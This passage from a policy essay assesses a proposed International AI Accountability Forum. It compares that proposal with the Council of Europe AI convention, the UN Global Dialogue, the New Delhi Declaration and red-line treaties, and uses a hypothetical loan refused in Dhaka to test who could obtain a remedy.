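No state is known to have joined the IAAF or signed any of its instruments. Digital Terminal calls the forum "the world's first permanent multilateral institution" devoted to AI regulation and liability, but names no member state. In international law and diplomacy, a multilateral institution normally has several states as members. At present the IAAF is a private initiative with a charter written for states. Until states join, its Conference of Parties cannot bind anyone, and there are no governments to fill the twelve council seats for the Global South.

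The speakers in May included Manoj Kumar, an additional secretary in India's law ministry; Rajesh Bindal, a retired Supreme Court judge; and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Bindal, then still on the court, and the head of India's competition regulator had also spoken at the 2025 conference, according to the Competition Commission of India (2025). Digital Terminal's *ICCC 2025 Focuses on Building a Secure and Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025) reported that the 2025 conference was an official pre-summit event of the government's India-AI Impact Summit. So Duggal has access to officials and some recognition from the Indian government. But participants, not governments, adopted the 2025 document, as they had the earlier ones.

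Digital Terminal blurs this difference by listing the Compact among instruments "already adopted by the Global South", next to the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Governments did endorse the declaration. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports endorsements from 91 countries and international organisations and describes the text as voluntary and non-binding. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs promises cooperation on AI "while respecting national sovereignty". That states accepted these terms does not suggest they would accept a reversed burden of proof or a tribunal.

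The forum could still become multilateral if governments negotiated and ratified a charter. The Architecture provides for a working group to which ministries "will be invited", which would be a more realistic start than asking them to accept a finished institution. Governments would probably want to renegotiate the clause that makes a named private lawyer the founding chairman. They might also ask how the IAAF relates to the Global AI Governance Council, another New Delhi body, which a summit chaired by Duggal recommended in July 2025.

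### An Indian law and the approach of superintelligence

Six days after the IAAF meeting, Duggal called for a dedicated Indian law on AI. In *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*, an agency report in The Tribune of 20 May, he described the Information Technology Act of 2000 as "thoroughly inadequate" for regulating AI and said the data protection act of 2023 also fell short. He asked for a National AI Accountability Authority and rules on keeping Indians' data in the country.

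He also spoke in favour of "minimal regulation", partly to describe what trade bodies want. That is hard to reconcile with compulsory impact assessments, seven-year logs and a reversed burden of proof. A law could be minimal if it applied these duties only to systems that can do serious damage, but Duggal did not make that distinction in the interview. He repeated the call for a comprehensive law at a summit he chaired in June. Amar Patnaik, a former member of India's upper house, gave him some support there, saying that many AI systems lack transparent audit trails (The Week, 2026). Patnaik also warned that AI systems could reuse data for purposes other than the original, a risk that large stores of agent logs would increase.

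Duggal's argument had become more urgent by September. *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (Chundawat, 2026) reports his view that AGI might arrive by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, with superintelligence possibly following within a few years. Duggal said that no country yet had a law specifically on agentic AI and that India could set the standard for the Global South. He did not define AGI or give his own evidence for the dates, referring instead to remarks by Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

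If the dates are roughly right, a treaty will come too late. The UN cybercrime convention took five years and is still not in force. A national law is quicker, which is a good reason to begin with one, but an Indian law could only restrict the use of a superintelligent system in India. It could not stop a company in California from building a system that might threaten Indians even if it were never offered for sale in India. The 2025 conference's containment protocols address that danger more directly, but they would need the agreement of the states where the developers work. The published summaries of the IAAF instruments and the Architecture contain no specific provision on AGI.

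### Algorithmic sovereignty and harmonisation

In 2015 Duggal called for the "complete harmonization" of divergent national laws, but in 2026 he wants each state to set its own rules for the AI systems on its territory. The two aims conflict if every state uses that freedom fully. For example, one country might require a company to keep its agents' logs for seven years while another orders it to delete them after one. The company would then need a separate system for each market.

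Duggal proposes combining national autonomy with minimum global standards, which means giving up complete harmonisation. In *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (Duggal, 2026), he describes his principles as portable and offers them for adoption in any legal system. This fits the 2015 idea of a short treaty on common principles that states would be free to supplement.

The essay presents sovereignty as a break with an order in which AI systems operate under the rules of their developer's home country wherever they are used. But states can already regulate foreign products sold on their territory, and Duggal himself notes that the European Union's AI Act protects people in Europe. Many poorer states lack the means to enforce such rules. A company may have no office or assets in the country, and it may choose to leave a small market rather than open its system to inspectors.

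Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits of deployed AI systems across the Global South in a decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. She attributes the gap more to funding than to a shortage of skills, because nobody is required to pay for audits. Development and philanthropic funders could make audits a condition of their funding. A sovereign right to audit would change little unless a government also paid for the work or made companies pay.

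The proposed mutual legal assistance compact could lower the cost, because a small country could rely on a larger neighbour's audit. The two would have to agree on what an audit must test, so sovereignty over AI would in practice depend on some harmonisation. However, Magaard found that institutions often score people with models trained without data on their populations, so an audit in India might miss errors that affect people in Ghana. States could agree on the method and still test each system on local data.

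Another proposal in the Architecture, which reverses the burden of proof specifically for foreign AI providers, would make agreement harder. One argument for it is that a foreign company's records and engineers are usually beyond the reach of a local court. But a person who loses a job because of a faulty system faces much the same difficulty when a domestic company built it and keeps the records secret. A rule based on who holds the evidence would help victims in both cases and give the countries that are home to the largest AI developers less reason to stay out of a convention.

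## Comparison with other routes to global AI rules

In his essay for the launch of his forum in May 2026, Duggal complains that existing international rules on AI have no means of enforcement against private companies that operate across borders. He also argues that for three decades, the people who write technology law have at best consulted the Global South and "more often simply notified" it.

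The complaint about enforcement is correct for the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the declarations that governments issued at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but these are all soft law, so nobody expected them to bind companies. The complaint is harder to apply to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a treaty. Duggal calls the convention important but argues that it does not address the situation of a person in Lagos, Manila, Dhaka or Delhi who is wrongly refused credit by an imported AI system.

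### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It must also manage the risks of AI systems throughout their life, consider whether to ban certain uses, and give an independent body the power to oversee compliance. Where a system significantly affects human rights, people must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions.

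The convention is weaker on private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report that these may include voluntary measures. Its own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the unequal treatment, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

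Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that earlier drafts of the convention covered public and private actors alike and gave people specific rights, such as access to records and human review. The negotiators removed both the equal coverage and these rights in the July 2023 draft. Stoyanova does not consider the convention empty, because states can still regulate companies on its basis, much as they do under the European Convention on Human Rights.

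There are three exemptions:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption matters for the containment measures that Duggal's 2025 conference called for on artificial general intelligence, because a company could train a dangerous model for months before the convention applied to it. The parties are still supposed to exchange information about risks that arise in research.

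The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

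India and Bangladesh cannot join the convention yet, because only member states, the EU and the non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign it. Any other state has to wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which any existing party can block.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN process is open to every country but cannot make binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to UN News (2026). Their main task is to summarize the evidence each year. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025) requires this summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but not tell governments which law to pass.

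The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

The case for this route is that governments need to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules, and that countries without an AI industry have few other places to take part. According to Mila (2026), the research institute founded by panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the co-chairs describe their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink.

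It has also produced some practical proposals. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI and a network for building AI skills. They consider the UN a leading force in AI governance, but they are not neutral observers, since their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international panel to the UN.

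Agreement on rules is less advanced. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law. The recurring theme across the statements was access to the technology.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Governments that rarely agree have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the United States, China, Russia, India, the EU, Iran and Israel among the endorsers.

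The New Delhi Declaration's voluntary terms and subject matter help explain why the participants could all agree to it. The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and deals mostly with access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. On security, the participants recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

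The declaration is still useful for what it covers. Shared computing resources and training for officials don't require a treaty, and many developing countries want them more urgently than liability rules. The declaration also gives officials from rival states a text they have all accepted and could build on later.

### Framework conventions and red lines

A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states to decide how to carry them out. More specific agreements can follow. According to Stoyanova, the committee that did the preparatory work for the Council of Europe's treaty thought that detailed duties might be premature, that states would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Duggal's 2015 proposal for a short treaty of accepted principles was close to a framework convention, although he didn't use the term.

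A treaty on red lines would instead ban a few uses of AI outright. A 2021 report by the UN human rights office recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and Hickok and colleagues note that campaigners for red lines have relied on it. The most developed talks concern autonomous weapons, with government experts discussing a binding instrument against those that cannot comply with the laws of war. Duggal's 2025 conference also asked for treaties on this subject.

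Red lines have the advantage that each requires states to settle only one question. But a short list of bans would leave out most everyday harms, including the one in Duggal's essay.

### A loan refused in Dhaka

Duggal gives the example of a model that a company trains in one country, hosts in a second and sells from a third, and that harms someone in a fourth. Suppose an American laboratory trains the model, servers in Ireland host it, and a British company sells it to a private bank in Dhaka. The bank uses it to score loan applications and wrongly rejects a shopkeeper's.

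She has no claim under the Council of Europe convention, because it is not in force. She would probably have none even if the United States and Britain ratified it, because Bangladesh would not be a party and states generally owe human rights duties only to people within their territory or control. The Irish servers would not help much either. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU, which probably does not cover a system used by a bank in Dhaka.

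Her position would be better if Bangladesh could join. The Council of Europe lists decisions on creditworthiness among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. If the model gave her a lower score because she was a woman, Bangladesh would have to make sure she had a remedy, but it would have some discretion over how far to regulate private banks. If the model confused her with another customer, it would be harder to show that the mistake violated her human rights. She would also have to use national procedures, because the convention does not create an international court or complaints body for individuals.

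The convention does not ignore wrongly refused credit, if that is what Duggal means. But, as he says, it does nothing for people in countries that have not joined, and most countries cannot join yet.

All four countries in the example endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The shopkeeper still could not claim anything under it, because it creates no rights, no complaints procedure and no duties for the bank.

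Duggal's rules would give her the most protection if Bangladesh adopted them. She would have the right to an explanation and to contest the decision, and the burden of proof would be on the bank and its British supplier. His logging rule would probably not help, because it applies to AI agents above a certain level of autonomy and this model only produces a score.

Getting money from the British company would be harder. A court in Dhaka could order it to pay, but if the company had no assets in Bangladesh, the shopkeeper would have to ask a British court to enforce the judgment. Duggal's rules would not oblige the British court to enforce it unless Britain had also joined the convention.

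Domestic law could provide much of what would help the shopkeeper. Bangladesh could require banks to explain their decisions and prove that their models work without waiting for any other state. The bank's offices and money are in Dhaka. A treaty would add access to evidence abroad and a way to enforce judgments there, but only if the United States, Ireland and Britain joined, so a treaty among countries of the Global South would not be enough.

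### Broad or narrow scope

Duggal wants one convention for cyberlaw, cybersecurity and AI. A broad treaty lets states trade concessions, so a country might accept safety rules in exchange for access to technology. It also avoids gaps between separate agreements. But the long argument over which offences to include in the UN cybercrime convention suggests that each added subject gives another state a reason to stay out.

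A narrow treaty can also take years. Guterres was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2019, and the talks were still under way in November 2026. A framework convention is a compromise between a broad treaty and a narrow one, because it can start with general principles and leave the difficult subjects to later agreements.

If governments cannot agree on a ban after years of weapons talks, adding the same ban to a much larger treaty is unlikely to help. An agreement would make the argument for regulating AI one subject at a time much stronger.

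### Binding or voluntary form

The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsements when it came out two days after the summit, while the Council of Europe convention took 20 months to get its first ratification. This difference in speed is the main practical argument for voluntary texts, especially since AI can change a great deal in 20 months.

Voluntary texts can also shape binding ones. The Council of Europe convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and its drafters also took account of UNESCO's recommendation and the Bletchley Declaration. Duggal is right that voluntary texts lack enforcement, but his criticism leaves out their influence on binding ones.

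A government can endorse a voluntary declaration and change nothing. A treaty can be almost as weak if its duties are vague, and the Council of Europe convention leaves a lot up to each state. But the convention requires every party to report, within two years of joining, on what it has done, and the New Delhi Declaration does not. Once those reports exist, researchers could check whether parties changed their laws more than similar countries that only endorsed declarations. Until then, the claim that binding rules work better for AI is plausible but untested.

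### Who writes the rules

Duggal's complaint about exclusion fits the Council of Europe convention fairly well. Eleven non-European states took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The complaint is much weaker against UNESCO's recommendation and the UN Dialogue, since both organisations include nearly every country.

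Countries that take part in negotiations may still have little influence. Poorer countries often send small delegations, and a few large states can dominate a meeting of 170. Developing countries therefore have reason to prepare a common position, which is roughly what Duggal proposes.

However, their governments may not want his proposals. Duggal's essay is mainly about accountability and remedies for individuals, while the Group of 77's statement in Geneva did not mention human rights. The members may have left the subject out because they disagree about it, so the omission does not prove that they oppose his ideas. Their support would be clearer if a group of governments brought a text on liability or remedies to the New York Dialogue in May 2027. If they ask only for computing power and training, it will be hard to present Duggal's rules as the demand of the Global South.

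### How to reach a foreign company

Under Duggal's doctrine of "Sovereign AI Accountability", a country has a responsibility as well as a right to regulate foreign AI systems on its territory. Bangladesh would have little leverage over a supplier that could leave without losing much business.

Another approach would place duties on the company's home state. Britain could agree to let the shopkeeper sue in its courts, or to make British companies hand over records to foreign courts. Duggal's doctrine does little to encourage this, because it places responsibility on the country where the system is used. The Council of Europe convention encourages cooperation but does not require a party to enforce another state's judgments.

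Governments can also deal with companies directly. The Council of Europe (2026) has signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, invited AI executives to join its leaders at Évian. Such contacts can be faster than a treaty, but they depend on the company's goodwill and give people outside the agreement nothing to enforce.

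It would help to know how often regulators in smaller countries ask foreign AI suppliers for records, and how often they get them. Better-funded national regulators may be enough if most suppliers comply, but the case for placing duties on the suppliers' home states is strong if most refuse.

### Whether the United States and China would join

Sceptics argue that rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, rules out a universal treaty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mostly in these two countries. A treaty without them would leave out many of the companies it most needed to cover. But each has a reason not to accept limits first, since it would fall behind if the other cheated.

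American officials have also openly rejected the idea. The United States alone pushed back when speakers at the UN discussed the new Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. The Inquirer quotes an American objection, made about the UN panel, to giving authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes may influence.

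Kratsios also said that AI governance "must be local", according to Lokmat Times (2026). The phrase resembles Duggal's idea of algorithmic sovereignty, but Kratsios was urging countries to build their own AI on American technology. A country that did so would keep the legal right to regulate its systems but would depend on American suppliers to keep them running.

China's position is harder to judge. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and takes part in the UN process, but it did not help negotiate the Council of Europe convention. The bloc known as the Group of 77 and China has been silent on human rights, which suggests that China would find it hard to accept a treaty based on human rights, while the present American government would find it hard to accept one run by the UN.

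The reply to the sceptics is that rivals do make treaties when they fear the same thing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is limited because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, while checking what happens inside a data centre is harder and would probably require inspections or monitoring equipment. The two countries' endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration is even weaker evidence, since it required almost nothing of them.

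The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but has not yet ratified it. Civil society groups argued that the participation of states such as the United States diluted the convention's safeguards. This is hard to check because the negotiating positions are confidential. If the groups are right, the other states gave up some protection to bring in a reluctant power.

A treaty can be useful without every state joining. A coalition with large markets could require any company that sells there to explain its credit decisions, wherever it trained the model. Such rules would deal with many harms from AI products, but not with the danger of a highly capable system escaping human control in the United States or China. The sceptics are right that both powers have to take part in addressing that risk, but a narrow agreement between the two could come before a universal treaty.

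A universal treaty as broad as the one Duggal proposes therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. It would look more likely if the United States ratified the Council of Europe convention, and more likely still if the United States and China agreed in writing to even one limit, with a way to check compliance.
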